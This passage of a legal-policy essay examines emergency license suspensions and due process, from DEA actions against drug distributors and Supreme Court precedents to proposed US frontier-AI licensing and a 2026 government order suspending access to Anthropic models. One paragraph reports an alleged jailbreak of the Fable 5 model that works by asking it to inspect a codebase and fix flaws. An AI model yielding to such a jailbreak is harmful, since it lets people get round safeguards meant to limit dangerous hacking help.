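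Cardinal objected that DEA rules required the agency to state its findings in the suspension order, so the court should judge the order only by what it stated. Walton accepted the DEA's reply that a summary was enough, partly by deferring to the agency's reading of its own rule. The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed that kind of deference in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), so a court today might be more willing to decide for itself what "findings" means.

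Letting an agency explain an emergency afterward is risky because it may give better reasons than it had at the time. Walton reduced this risk by checking the new explanation, from DEA Administrator Michele Leonhart, against the certified record. The restraining order also stayed in force, so Cardinal was not under suspension while the DEA prepared that explanation.

In *Keysource Medical, Inc. v. Attorney General of the United States et al*, a case about another distributor, the court modified the suspension on June 17, 2011, and heard seven witnesses on July 5 and 6 before ruling for the government. Live testimony gives a company a better chance to challenge the agency's account, but Walton's method holds the agency more closely to what it knew when it acted.

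### Whether the danger was imminent

Walton denied the injunction on February 29. He asked only whether Leonhart's finding that Lakeland was an imminent danger was "arbitrary and capricious", not whether he agreed with it. An agency passes that test if it considered the relevant evidence and gave a rational explanation. Walton applied the test generously because Congress had left the finding to Leonhart's discretion and had not precisely defined "imminent danger".

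Leonhart cited more than the size of the orders. Sanford had about 53,570 residents and 14 pharmacies, and the two CVS stores had dispensed 7.2 million doses of oxycodone in roughly three years. One CVS pharmacist said customers often asked for brands of oxycodone by their street names. Another called many of her customers "shady" and limited how many oxycodone prescriptions she filled each day so she would have enough for "real pain patients". Lakeland's staff told the DEA that they had no contact with chain pharmacies because headquarters dealt with those stores, and CVS staff said they had never dealt with anyone from Cardinal.

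Cardinal's best argument was that all this was in the past. It had dropped two of the four pharmacies before the DEA inspected them and had cut sales to the others. The DEA had also waited more than three months after inspecting Lakeland. Walton replied that past sales could show a continuing pattern, and that the agency should not be faulted for studying the evidence before taking such a serious step.

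That is a reasonable defense of the delay, since the DEA had to review the documents it obtained under the warrant. It does not explain why the agency could not have warned Cardinal and asked for a response during that time. Cardinal wrote to the DEA on October 27, during the investigation, to describe its program against diversion. Leonhart counted part of the letter against Cardinal because the company seemed to expect the DEA to identify problem pharmacies.

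Her better evidence of a current danger was that Lakeland had sold unusually large amounts of oxycodone to more than 25 other pharmacies in 2011. Without those sales, the case for an emergency would have been doubtful, because Cardinal had already stopped or reduced sales to the four worst customers. But the suspension order had named only those four, and the court received the evidence about the other pharmacies only after Walton asked for a fuller explanation.

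The order also stated that sales to the four pharmacies rose by 803 percent from 2008 to 2009, but the DEA had compared two months of 2008 with all of 2009. Walton agreed with Cardinal that the figure was misleading, but found that a fair comparison still showed steady increases from 2009 to 2011. The error did not change the result, but a company with good data could have pointed out such a mistake in a day if the DEA had shown it the figures first.

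### Too big to be badly hurt

To get an injunction, Cardinal also had to show that it would probably suffer irreparable harm, meaning serious harm that a court could not remedy later. It expected to lose customers and spend more on shipping drugs from other states. It could not recover these losses from the government, which is generally immune from such claims.

Walton thought the losses were too small and too vague. Cardinal estimated that the 2007 suspensions of three warehouses had cost it about $1 billion in annual sales, less than one percent of its 2011 revenue. Suspending one warehouse would presumably cost less. The company could not say how many customers it had lost the first time or expected to lose now. On the day of the ruling, Cardinal Health (2012) said that it would activate its contingency plans and try to serve customers with "minimal disruption", which gave some support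 to Walton's view.

This reasoning is hard on large companies. A wholesaler with one warehouse could argue that a suspension threatened its existence, which courts treat as irreparable harm. Cardinal could lose hundreds of millions of dollars through a mistaken suspension and still fail to show irreparable harm. But the test is meant to identify who needs urgent help from a court, and Cardinal needed it less than a taxi driver who cannot pay his rent.

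Cardinal had a better argument in the harm to patients. Walton did not count this as harm to Cardinal, but he accepted that the public had an interest in patients getting their medicine on time. He thought other distributors and Cardinal's other warehouses could supply them, with some delay. At the end of the hearing, Cardinal asked to keep supplying hospitals and other non-retail customers from Lakeland. Walton refused, saying he could not grant part of an injunction he had just denied. The DEA's evidence concerned retail pharmacies, so the agency could have written a narrower order itself.

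### The due process claim

Walton accepted that Cardinal's registration was property. He wrote that the government may suspend a registration before a hearing when it has to protect public health and safety, as long as a prompt hearing follows, and he thought the DEA's promise of a hearing "as early as reasonably possible" was sufficient. Cardinal did not challenge the statute itself. It argued that due process allows suspension before a hearing only in a real emergency, and that a court must decide whether one exists without deferring to the agency.

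Walton's first answer was that Congress had given the decision to the Administrator. That answer is weak against a constitutional argument, because Congress cannot decide what due process requires. A stronger reply is that the Supreme Court did not require an emergency in *Love*, and in *Mallen* it asked for "substantial assurance" that the suspension was not baseless.

The DEA's assurance came from its own investigators, without review by a grand jury or court. But distributors report their own oxycodone shipments to the agency, so Cardinal could hardly dispute most of the sales figures and instead argued over what they meant.

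The timing of the hearing was probably easier to challenge. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Cardinal loses this round of litigation with DEA over Lakeland DC suspension* (2012) reported that the DEA had scheduled it for April 3, 61 days after the suspension order. Cardinal had no equivalent of Mallen's 90-day limit on the wait for a decision.

### An emergency that became a penalty

Cardinal appealed, and the federal appeals court in Washington temporarily blocked the suspension, according to a March 5 report, *DC Circ. Lifts Shipping Ban On Cardinal Health* (Goldberg, 2012). The court lifted that stay later in the month, according to *Appeals court lifts stay; suspension of Cardinal's Fla. distribution center license reinstated* (Drug Store News).

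On May 14 Cardinal and the DEA settled. Under the DEA's *Administrative Memorandum of Agreement* (2012), Cardinal accepted that the DEA's allegations would be grounds for revoking Lakeland's registration, and admitted that its checks on some pharmacies had been inadequate. It agreed to visit pharmacies that placed suspicious orders, have two people approve higher limits for large customers, and send the DEA monthly sales reports. It also dropped its court cases. In return, the DEA promised to lift the suspension on May 14, 2014, if Cardinal complied.

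The emergency suspension had therefore become a two-year penalty without a decision by the DEA's judge. Cardinal stated in the agreement that it was settling without "any degree of duress". Given the evidence, it probably had good reasons to settle even apart from the suspension. But a suspension that lasts through every appeal gives even a company with a good case a strong reason to settle, because it may have to win twice before it can reopen.

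The settlement limited the damage. Cardinal Health (2012) said that the warehouse would stay open for its other operations and that the DEA planned no action against its other facilities. The agreement left the government free to seek fines, and Cardinal later paid $34 million over Lakeland and two other investigations, plus $10 million over a subsidiary, according to DEA's *United States Reaches $34 Million Settlement With Cardinal Health For Civil Penalties* (2016). Cardinal acknowledged that it had failed to report suspicious orders from January 2009 to the day of the 2012 settlement.

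In *Holiday CVS, L.L.C. v. Holder* (2012), the D.C. Circuit dismissed the two CVS stores' challenge to their emergency suspensions because the DEA had by then revoked their registrations. The stores had also missed the deadline to appeal the revocations. The court vacated the lower court's ruling in the DEA's favor without deciding whether there had been an emergency. An agency's emergency finding can escape appellate review in this way whenever the agency finishes the main case before the appeal is decided.

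### Congress defines the danger

Congress defined "imminent danger" in the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act of 2016. As DEA's *Administrative Actions* explains, the agency must now show "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" of death, serious bodily harm or abuse of a controlled substance. The threat must result from the company's failure to meet its obligations. Pharmacy Times' *Pharmacy Receives DEA Immediate Suspension of Registration* adds that the threat must be of harm that will occur "in the absence of an immediate suspension".

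The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia (2019) called this an "even higher threshold". The case involved a pharmacy that dispensed Subutex, a treatment for opioid addiction, to patients who might have been able to take a related drug, Suboxone. Pharmacy Times reports that the DEA had not concluded that any particular patient had abused or diverted either drug, and had apparently treated such prescriptions themselves as a sign of drug abuse. The judge ruled for the pharmacy. In 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dissolve the suspension of another pharmacy, Gulf Med, so courts do not dissolve every suspension under the new test.

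Lakeland's suspension might well have survived under the new definition, which counts drug abuse as harm. When a pharmacy receives 26 times the usual supply of oxycodone, some of it seems likely to reach people who abuse it. But the DEA would have had to explain why abuse was still likely after Cardinal had changed its sales, and Walton could no longer have relied on the lack of a definition to relax his review.

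### Morris & Dickson's five-year wait

On May 2, 2018, the DEA used the amended power to suspend both registrations of Morris & Dickson, a Louisiana company that Quarles' *It's (Apparently) Never Too Late* describes as the country's fourth-largest drug wholesaler. According to DEA's *Morris & Dickson Co., LLC; Decision and Order* (2023), the company had shipped about 12,000 unusually large orders of oxycodone and hydrocodone since January 2014 and had reported three suspicious orders. The company told investigators that it kept no record of possibly suspicious orders once it had cleared them.

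Morris & Dickson obtained a temporary restraining order, and the DEA withdrew the suspension after 16 days. The revocation case continued, but the company could keep shipping. The table compares the progress of this case with that of the CVS case.

| Step | CVS stores | Morris & Dickson |
|---|---|---|
| DEA orders suspension | February 2012 | May 2, 2018 |
| DEA's judge recommends revocation | June 8, 2012 | August 29, 2019 |
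| Administrator orders revocation | August 31, 2012 | May 19, 2023 |

The CVS case took about seven months and the Morris & Dickson case just over five years. The Administrator had the judge's recommendation and the full record in the Morris & Dickson case in November 2019 but took another three and a half years to act. The company asked to reopen the record in January 2022, but by then the Administrator had already had the case for two years.

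If the DEA was right about the danger in 2018, it left the public exposed for five years. But if the company had stayed suspended all that time, it might have lost its business before the agency decided whether it should. Section 824(d) would have allowed such a long suspension because it sets no deadline for the DEA to finish. *Barchi* would give a company suspended that long a strong constitutional argument, but the company would have to go to court to make it.

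At the hearing, the company's expert also showed that the DEA had used the wrong starting point in its formula for identifying unusually large orders, which made the list of suspicious orders too long. The DEA admitted the mistake and corrected it. As in Cardinal's case, the company had found a statistical error that favored the agency. The company still lost, because the corrected figures and its own admissions showed serious failures.

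The case also ended slowly. In DEA's *Morris & Dickson Co., LLC; Order* (2023), the Administrator considered the company's request to delay the revocation by at least 90 to 120 days. Gilbert (2023), in *Another Mystery Solved*, noted that the revocation would take effect 90 days after publication, not the usual 30. On June 2, Morris & Dickson (2023) announced an appeal and told customers that it was "business as usual". DEA (2024) then announced a settlement in which the company admitted the wrongdoing the Administrator had found, forfeited $19 million and gave up one of its two registrations.

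### Emergency orders in aviation and nuclear power

In aviation, Congress separated the question of whether there is an emergency from whether the license holder did anything wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses pilots, mechanics and airlines. When it suspends or revokes one of their certificates, the holder can appeal to a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board. The appeal normally puts the order on hold, but not if the FAA declares that safety requires the order to take effect immediately.

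Under section 44709 of the federal transportation laws, the holder then has 48 hours to ask the Board to review only the emergency finding. The Board must rule within five days of the request. If it finds no emergency, the holder can keep working while the appeal continues. The Board must decide the whole appeal within 60 days. Cardinal would have waited about that long just for its DEA hearing to start.

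The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear reactors and users of radioactive materials, can also make an order effective immediately. A licensee can ask the presiding official to set aside the immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The agency's staff need only show adequate evidence, a standard close to probable cause. The order stays in force while the official decides, and if the licensee wins, the ruling goes to the commissioners before it takes effect.

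The aviation procedure protects a license holder better because it has fixed deadlines and an outside agency applies them. The NRC's version gives more weight to safety, which is understandable given the risk of radiation leaks. Both let a license holder challenge the emergency without first contesting every accusation. A DEA registrant has to bring that challenge in federal court, where the outcome may depend on how much the judge defers to the agency and how quickly the registrant can get the agency's records.

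## Why suspension may come first and why the hearing must follow soon

The table compares the seven cases. The U.S. Supreme Court decided the first five, a federal appeals court decided *Nnebe*, and a single trial judge decided *Cardinal Health*.

| Case | Trigger, and who had found the facts | How long the suspension could last | Hearing and decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dixon v. Love* (1977), truck driver | Repeated traffic convictions, found by courts | At least 12 months (a revocation) | Date set within 20 days of a request; no deadline for a decision | Illinois won |
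| *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), driver | Refusal of a breath test, reported by the arresting officer | 90 days | Hearing the same day; decision in 1 to 10 days | Massachusetts won |
| *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), horse trainer | Positive drug test, reported by the racing board's own official | 15 days | No deadline for a hearing; decision up to 30 days after it | New York could suspend first but lost over the later hearing |
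| *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), bank president | Indictment by a grand jury | Until the criminal case ended | Hearing within 30 days of a request (set for day 19); decision within 60 more | FDIC won |
| *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), campus police officer | Arrest and felony charges by state police | No fixed limit | First meeting with officials after 23 days | University could suspend first; lower courts had to judge the delay |
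| *Nnebe v. Daus* (2011 and 2019), taxi drivers | Arrest by police on a listed charge | Until the criminal case ended | Hearing within 10 days of a request, but only on the charge | New York City could suspend first, but its hearings violated due process |
| *Cardinal Health v. Holder* (2012), drug distributor | Oxycodone sales, examined by the DEA's own investigators | Until all proceedings and appeals ended | Hearing set for day 61; no deadline for a decision | Judge refused to block the suspension |

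In every case the courts let the government act before a full hearing. The government lost only in *Barchi* and *Nnebe*, both times because the process it offered afterward was inadequate.

### The reason for speed

The U.S. Supreme Court came closest to a general rule for suspending first in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), which requires an important government interest that calls for prompt action and substantial assurance that the suspension is not baseless. In *Homar*, Pennsylvania's lawyer asked the justices to make that formula the explicit rule. Justice Scalia applied the *Mathews* test instead, but he relied on much the same two factors: the public's trust in its police as the interest, and the arrest and charges as the assurance.

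The first condition has rarely prevented a state from acting before a hearing. *Bell v. Burson* is the main case in which the state's interest was too weak, because Georgia only wanted to secure money for accident victims. Since then the Court has accepted safe roads, honest horse racing, sound banks and trustworthy police officers as reasons to act before a hearing.

Justice Stewart would have asked how much harm a delay would do. Most of these agencies would have struggled to answer, because they had themselves waited weeks or months to act. Illinois revoked Love's license 67 days after his last conviction, and Massachusetts suspended Montrym 23 days after his arrest. New York waited 16 days after it had the test result, the FDIC 47 days after the indictment, and the DEA 99 days after inspecting Cardinal's warehouse. Only the university and New York City's taxi commission acted within a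 few days.

### Who has checked the facts

The second condition matters more. The next table ranks the checks mainly by how independent they were of the agency and whether anyone had heard the other side.

| Check on the facts | Case | What it left unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Court convictions | *Love* | Nothing that Love disputed |
| Grand jury indictment | *Mallen* | Whether an indicted president endangered his bank |
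| Arrest and felony charges | *Homar* | Whether a judge would find enough evidence |
| Arresting officer's sworn report | *Montrym* | Whether the driver had received the required warning |
| Notice of an arrest, without the facts behind it | *Nnebe* | What the driver had done, and whether he was dangerous |
| Agency's own expert | *Barchi* | Whether the test was right, and whether the trainer was at fault |
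| Agency's own investigators | *Cardinal Health* | Whether the danger was continuing |

Suspending a license without a prior hearing was easy to justify when the driver had earlier convictions. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Love* that state courts in North Dakota, Nebraska and New York and federal courts in Vermont and Virginia had already upheld such suspensions.

The Supreme Court has gone as far down the list as an agency's own expert, in *Barchi*, where the suspension lasted 15 days and the trainer had known about the accusation for 16 days and had given investigators his side. In *Cardinal Health*, the DEA's own staff both gathered the evidence and judged what it meant, which goes further than *Barchi*, but that was one trial judge's ruling on a request for an injunction. Justice Stewart, dissenting in *Montrym* for four justices, would have stopped much higher on the list. He thought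 the suspension in *Love* was acceptable because it rested on convictions, and that a police affidavit was no substitute for them.

The ranking measures independence better than accuracy. A laboratory test is probably right more often than an arrest leads to a conviction. Independence still matters because an outsider has less reason to overlook a weak case. Nobody outside the racing board checked its laboratory's result before the board suspended Barchi's license.

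Except where there was a conviction, every check left unproved something the agency needed to show, and the law had to fill the gap. New York presumed that a trainer was at fault if his horse tested positive. Congress let the FDIC act if a banker "may" threaten public confidence. New York City used a list of crimes to decide which arrests showed that a taxi driver was dangerous. A license holder often has a better argument against one of these shortcuts than against the evidence. The taxi drivers could not deny that police had arrested them, but they won by challenging the inference that the arrests showed they were dangerous.

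Rules that an agency writes in advance can fairly make up for the lack of a hearing before suspension. Justice Blackmun made this point in *Love*, citing a 1972 article by the law professor James Freedman on summary action by agencies. But Illinois's rules set only the severity of the penalty. A later hearing is much more important when a rule also determines fault, as New York's did.

### Weaker evidence, earlier hearing

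The Supreme Court has generally wanted an earlier hearing when the evidence was weaker. Love had been convicted in court, and the justices accepted a schedule with no deadline for a decision. Mallen had been indicted, and they accepted a 90-day deadline. Montrym lost his license on an officer's statement, and they relied on the availability of a hearing the same day. Barchi lost his on an untested laboratory report, and they required a hearing that would finish "without appreciable delay".

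The Court has never announced this as a rule, though *Mallen* supports it by making the chance of a mistake one factor in judging a delay. *Homar* is consistent with it only because the Court did not decide how long the university could wait. *Cardinal Health* is harder to reconcile with it, since the DEA relied on its own investigators and set the hearing two months away. But Cardinal had reported its own sales to the agency, so the basic figures were more reliable than the DEA's reliance on its own investigators suggests.

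### Why the 90-day schedule passed and New York's failed

*Montrym* and *Barchi* are hard to reconcile at first. The Court decided them on the same day with the same five-justice majority, and neither state's law set a deadline for the hearing. Stewart pointed out in a footnote to his *Montrym* dissent that the Massachusetts statute, like New York's, did not say when an appeal had to begin, put the penalty on hold during the appeal, or require a prompt decision.

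The main difference was that, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, the parties in *Montrym* had stipulated that a driver could get a hearing as soon as he surrendered his license, while New York's lawyer only asserted that the racing board moved quickly. The New York statute did not assure trainers that it would. An agency that wants credit for holding prompt hearings is therefore much safer if its rules require them.

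*Mallen* was an easier case on this point because Congress had set an outer limit of 90 days. The Court compared that limit with the nine-month wait for a final decision in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), a wait it had declined to hold unconstitutional in itself. The comparison is generous to the FDIC, since *Loudermill* also required the employer to give the employee a brief hearing before firing him. Someone who has already had a chance to answer can reasonably wait longer for the full hearing.

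The Court did not decide in *Love* whether an open-ended schedule is acceptable, because the driver conceded that the hearing was adequate. After *Barchi*, a driver who challenged such a schedule would have a much better argument.

A prompt hearing is not enough if it cannot end the suspension. New York City's taxi drivers could get a hearing within ten days, sooner than the FDIC had offered Mallen one, but they won their challenge because the hearing could not end a suspension while the criminal charge was pending.

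### Short suspensions need faster hearings

Chief Justice Burger wrote in *Montrym* that the length of a possibly wrongful suspension is "an important factor", and faulted the lower court for ignoring it. Montrym faced a shorter suspension than Love, so by that measure he had less at stake.

But a short suspension may also be over before anyone reviews it. By Montrym's own estimate, a driver who disputed the facts waited seven to ten days for a decision, about a tenth of his suspension. By the day the Court ruled, Mallen's suspension would have lasted more than five times as long as the FDIC's 90 days, because his criminal appeal was still open. New York imposed the shortest of the three suspensions but allowed 30 days for writing a decision, twice the length of Barchi's entire suspension.

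An agency that imposes a short, fixed penalty can instead start it after the hearing. Barchi's 15-day suspension would have punished him just as much in August as in July. New York already did something similar in thoroughbred racing, where the law entitled licensees to a hearing before revocation and suspensions could be stayed during an appeal. In *Barchi* the U.S. Supreme Court let the state treat harness racing more strictly because of its history of corruption. That history is a reason to treat the two sports differently, but it is weak evidence that a 15-day penalty could not wait until after a hearing.

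A temporary suspension can also do permanent damage. Under *Homar*, courts must consider both the "length and finality" of a loss, and Justice Brennan had written in *Barchi* that when a short suspension causes irreparable harm, an "initial" loss quickly becomes "final". Justice Sonia Sotomayor later quoted a 2020 article reporting that 42 percent of people whose driver's licenses were suspended in New Jersey lost their jobs afterward. If that figure is roughly right, many drivers lose more than the length of their suspension suggests.

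### Culley v. Marshall: two borrowed cars

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Culley v. Marshall* (2024) is about property that the government seized, not licenses, but it deals with the same question of how soon a hearing must come. In February 2019, Alabama police stopped Halima Culley's son in a car she had bought for him to use at college. They found marijuana and a loaded handgun, arrested him for possessing marijuana and took the car. That same month, police elsewhere in Alabama took Lena Sutton's car after finding methamphetamine in it while a friend was driving.

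Alabama sought to keep both cars through civil forfeiture, a lawsuit in which the government claims property because of its connection to a crime, and filed the cases 10 and 13 days after the seizures. Both women won by showing that they had not known about the drugs, but Culley waited 20 months for her car and Sutton about 15. The women caused much of the delay themselves. Culley took six months to answer the complaint and another year to raise her defense, and the court then ruled for her within six weeks. An owner could also get a car back sooner by posting a bond worth twice the car's value.

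The women sued for damages, arguing that Alabama owed them an early hearing on whether it could hold the cars while the forfeiture cases continued. They lost 6–3. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that due process requires a timely forfeiture hearing but no separate preliminary one. He relied on two customs cases from the 1980s and on statutes going back to 1789 that let the government hold seized goods until trial.

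Courts decide whether a forfeiture hearing is timely using four factors from *Barker v. Wingo* (1972), a case about a criminal defendant's right to a speedy trial. The factors are the length of the delay, the reason for it, whether the owner asserted her rights, and whether the delay harmed her case or interests. In one of the customs cases, the Court applied these factors and excused an 18-month delay in filing because the government had been pursuing a related prosecution.

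Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, would have decided only which test applies and left the result to the lower courts. She noted that six appeals courts had applied the *Mathews* test to forfeiture schemes and split three to three, which she thought a flexible test should do when the schemes differ. She also stressed that agencies in 32 states and the federal system keep the proceeds of forfeitures. In *Culley v. Marshall*, the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal group that had backed the owners, says innocent people will now go weeks or months without a car they need for work or medical appointments.

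### Does Culley loosen the rule for licenses?

Kavanaugh's opinion in *Culley v. Marshall* probably does not directly govern license suspensions. It addresses only preliminary hearings in civil forfeiture and does not discuss *Barchi* or *Mallen*, which lower courts must still follow. Police can seize a car at once because the owner might hide or destroy it. A license is more like a house, which nobody can move and which the government normally cannot seize for forfeiture without a prior hearing. Agencies suspend licenses before a hearing because the holder might cause harm by continuing to work, and the forfeiture cases offer little guidance on when that reason is sufficient.

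An agency that suspends a license while it seeks revocation could argue that a timely revocation hearing is enough and that the holder has no right to an earlier hearing on the suspension. *Barchi* is a good answer to that argument because it requires a prompt hearing once a suspension begins. *Mallen* helps license holders less, because Congress had already given bankers a hearing and the Court did not have to decide whether the FDIC could have refused one.

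Much would also depend on which test a court used for delay. The *Mallen* test considers how likely it is that the agency made a mistake, while the *Barker* test instead considers whether the person demanded a hearing. A license holder with strong evidence of innocence would therefore prefer *Mallen*, while an agency would prefer *Barker* if the license holder had not demanded a hearing. The federal government told the Court that *Barker* and *Mathews* are not necessarily exclusive, so a judge might borrow from both.

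*Culley* weakens one basis for the taxi drivers' victory. The Second Circuit had relied partly on *Krimstock v. Kelly* (2002), which required early hearings for owners of seized cars, and *Culley* rejected that requirement. The drivers' other argument still holds, because New York City's ordinance required a direct and substantial threat and its hearings never addressed whether a driver posed one.

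Lower courts can still protect owners and license holders. Sotomayor noted that they can apply *Mathews* to complaints about poor notice, a biased decision maker or the standard of proof, and can find a delay unreasonable. Febus, Azadian and Duffy (2024) pointed out in *High Court Ruling Leaves Chance For Civil Forfeiture Reform* that legislatures can go further. Alabama itself now lets innocent owners ask for an expedited hearing.

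### Criticism of the pattern

None of the later cases required an emergency, which bears out Drinkwater-Lunn's claim that the Court had abandoned the emergency rule. But the old rule was looser than it sounded, since Stewart's own list of past emergencies included tax collection as well as diseased poultry and misbranded drugs. The better objection is that the government cannot give back a month of work the way it can refund a tax.

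Another complaint is that the Court judges procedures by how they work in ordinary cases, which harms the unusual person with a good defense. Burger replied that due process does not demand "perfect, error-free determinations". That is true, and no agency can hold a full hearing for everyone to find the few mistakes. But a short written response would catch some of them with little effort, and the Court has never explained well why an agency with weeks to spare should not have to allow one.

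Stewart also thought that hearings do more than improve accuracy. They protect people from officials who care too much about efficiency, and he considered it unfair to decide someone's case without hearing him. A prompt later hearing meets most of this objection, but only if the official running it is willing to change the result.

Gorsuch, who joined the majority in *Culley* along with Justice Clarence Thomas, questioned the *Mathews* test. He wrote that it was designed for benefits such as welfare and that courts should give government interests no special weight when the state takes private property. Licenses, like welfare, are created by statute, so his argument may not affect license cases.

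The concern about money is weaker for licenses than for cars, because a motor vehicle registry earns nothing by suspending a driver. But agencies are biased toward delay, because the public will blame them if they return a license too early and someone is hurt, while few people notice a license held too long. The Court acknowledged something close to this in *Mallen*, but treated it as a reason to give the agency more time.

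## What US proposals for frontier AI licenses say about suspension

As of late 2026, no American law requires a developer to get a license before training or deploying a frontier AI model. California and New York make the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither state has a license to suspend. In Congress, licensing is still only a proposal. Federal officials have used export and purchasing laws to restrict one developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Two federal courts have disagreed about whether the officials had to hear from the company first.

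### The licensing texts

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that could license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and take those licenses away. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. It proposed an independent body to license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The body could audit applicants, and license holders would have to maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents.

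A company that dropped one of these programs could presumably lose its license, but the framework does not describe how. It does not cover suspension, emergency orders, hearings, deadlines or court review. Such gaps are normal for an outline, but if Congress passed a bill with them, a developer's main statutory protection would be the warning and chance to comply in section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act.

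The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, went much further in its model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. The bill would create an agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to sort AI systems by level of concern and require permits for the more dangerous ones. Its emergency powers would let officials halt frontier AI work generally, as well as act against a single permit holder.

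Those powers raise different due process questions. A company can ask for a hearing on the facts if an agency suspends it for its conduct. The government usually doesn't have to offer individual hearings when it halts a whole industry, because the order does not depend on facts about any one company. A developer with an excellent safety record could therefore have less procedural protection under a general halt than a careless one whose permit the agency suspended.

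Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy, rather than a license, for systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over materials on request, including code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). They could not deploy a system unless they complied, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

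The ban on deployment resembles a license requirement, but a developer would satisfy it by cooperating with the program, however its model performed in the tests. The bill has no procedure for suspending a developer or for holding a hearing if the developer and the department disagree about compliance. A developer that thought a request for its model weights went too far would have to comply, keep its system off the market, or deploy and risk the daily fine. This could have much the same effect as a suspension without an official having to order one.

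### Fable 5

Even without a licensing law, Anthropic has faced something close to a summary suspension. On June 12, 2026, a few days after the company released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the government ordered it to suspend access to them for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. The order came in a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

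CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers because, according to Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*, it could not verify a user's nationality. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days.

Anthropic described the letter as an export control directive that cited "national security authorities". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the letter an escalation in the government's use of export controls on frontier models. Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, which probably explains why the order covered Anthropic's employees.

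The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which underlies most of Commerce's export rules, exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including section 558 and the usual provisions for court review. If the June letter relied on the 2018 act, Anthropic had no right under section 558(c) to a warning or a chance to fix the problem, though it could still have made a constitutional claim.

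The government apparently believed that someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. The Tech Portal's *US Govt asks Anthropic to cut access for its latest Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic said the technique consisted mostly of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and said the demonstration had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

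That is one side's account, and the government may have known more than it told the company. If the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, every day of delay would have given more people time to use it. But government experts could have quickly checked Anthropic's two main objections, that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other models could find them. The company also argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments", but the government did not state in the order what standard it had applied.

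The shutdown was also too short for a slow hearing to have been much use. The DEA scheduled Cardinal's hearing for 61 days after it suspended the company's warehouse. On that schedule, Anthropic's hearing would have come about six weeks after customers got Fable 5 back.

### The Defense Department and Claude

The court rulings arose from an earlier dispute. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a policy that banned its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

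On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused. He also said the department might instead declare it essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The department then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Section 3252 of the military procurement laws concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and section 4713 of the general procurement laws covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic challenged the first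 designation in a California trial court and the second in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

None of these measures suspended a license, but they barred a company from a line of business because officials considered the company a danger. They took effect before officials shared their evidence with the company.

### The California ruling

On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process. Anthropic had no license to rely on as the interest that due process protects, so it used a doctrine called "stigma-plus". Under this doctrine, the government deprives a person of liberty if it damages their reputation and also takes away a legal right or benefit. Lin found that the government had done both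 by labeling Anthropic a security risk and taking away its right to compete for federal work. She did not decide whether Anthropic's existing contracts were property.

She then applied the *Mathews* test and found a serious risk of error. The department's whole analysis was a four-page memorandum, written after the February 27 announcements. The department mainly feared that Anthropic might shut Claude off or change its behavior during a military operation. But the company had no access to a model once the department had deployed it, and the department tested and approved each new model first. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version.

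A letter from Anthropic could have corrected this mistake before the department acted. Cardinal and Morris & Dickson also found errors in the DEA's figures, but correcting them did not change the result. In Anthropic's case, the mistake concerned the main reason for the sanction. The case is a strong counterexample to the Supreme Court's usual doubt that a short written response would add much.

The government replied that Anthropic could ask the department to reconsider or go to court. Lin accepted that later process can be enough in an emergency, such as when the government freezes a suspected terrorist group's assets before they disappear. She found no such urgency here. The department controlled when it would deploy any future model, and on March 4, the day after it finalized the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.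 Secrecy was not an obstacle either, since the government later filed its entire record publicly.

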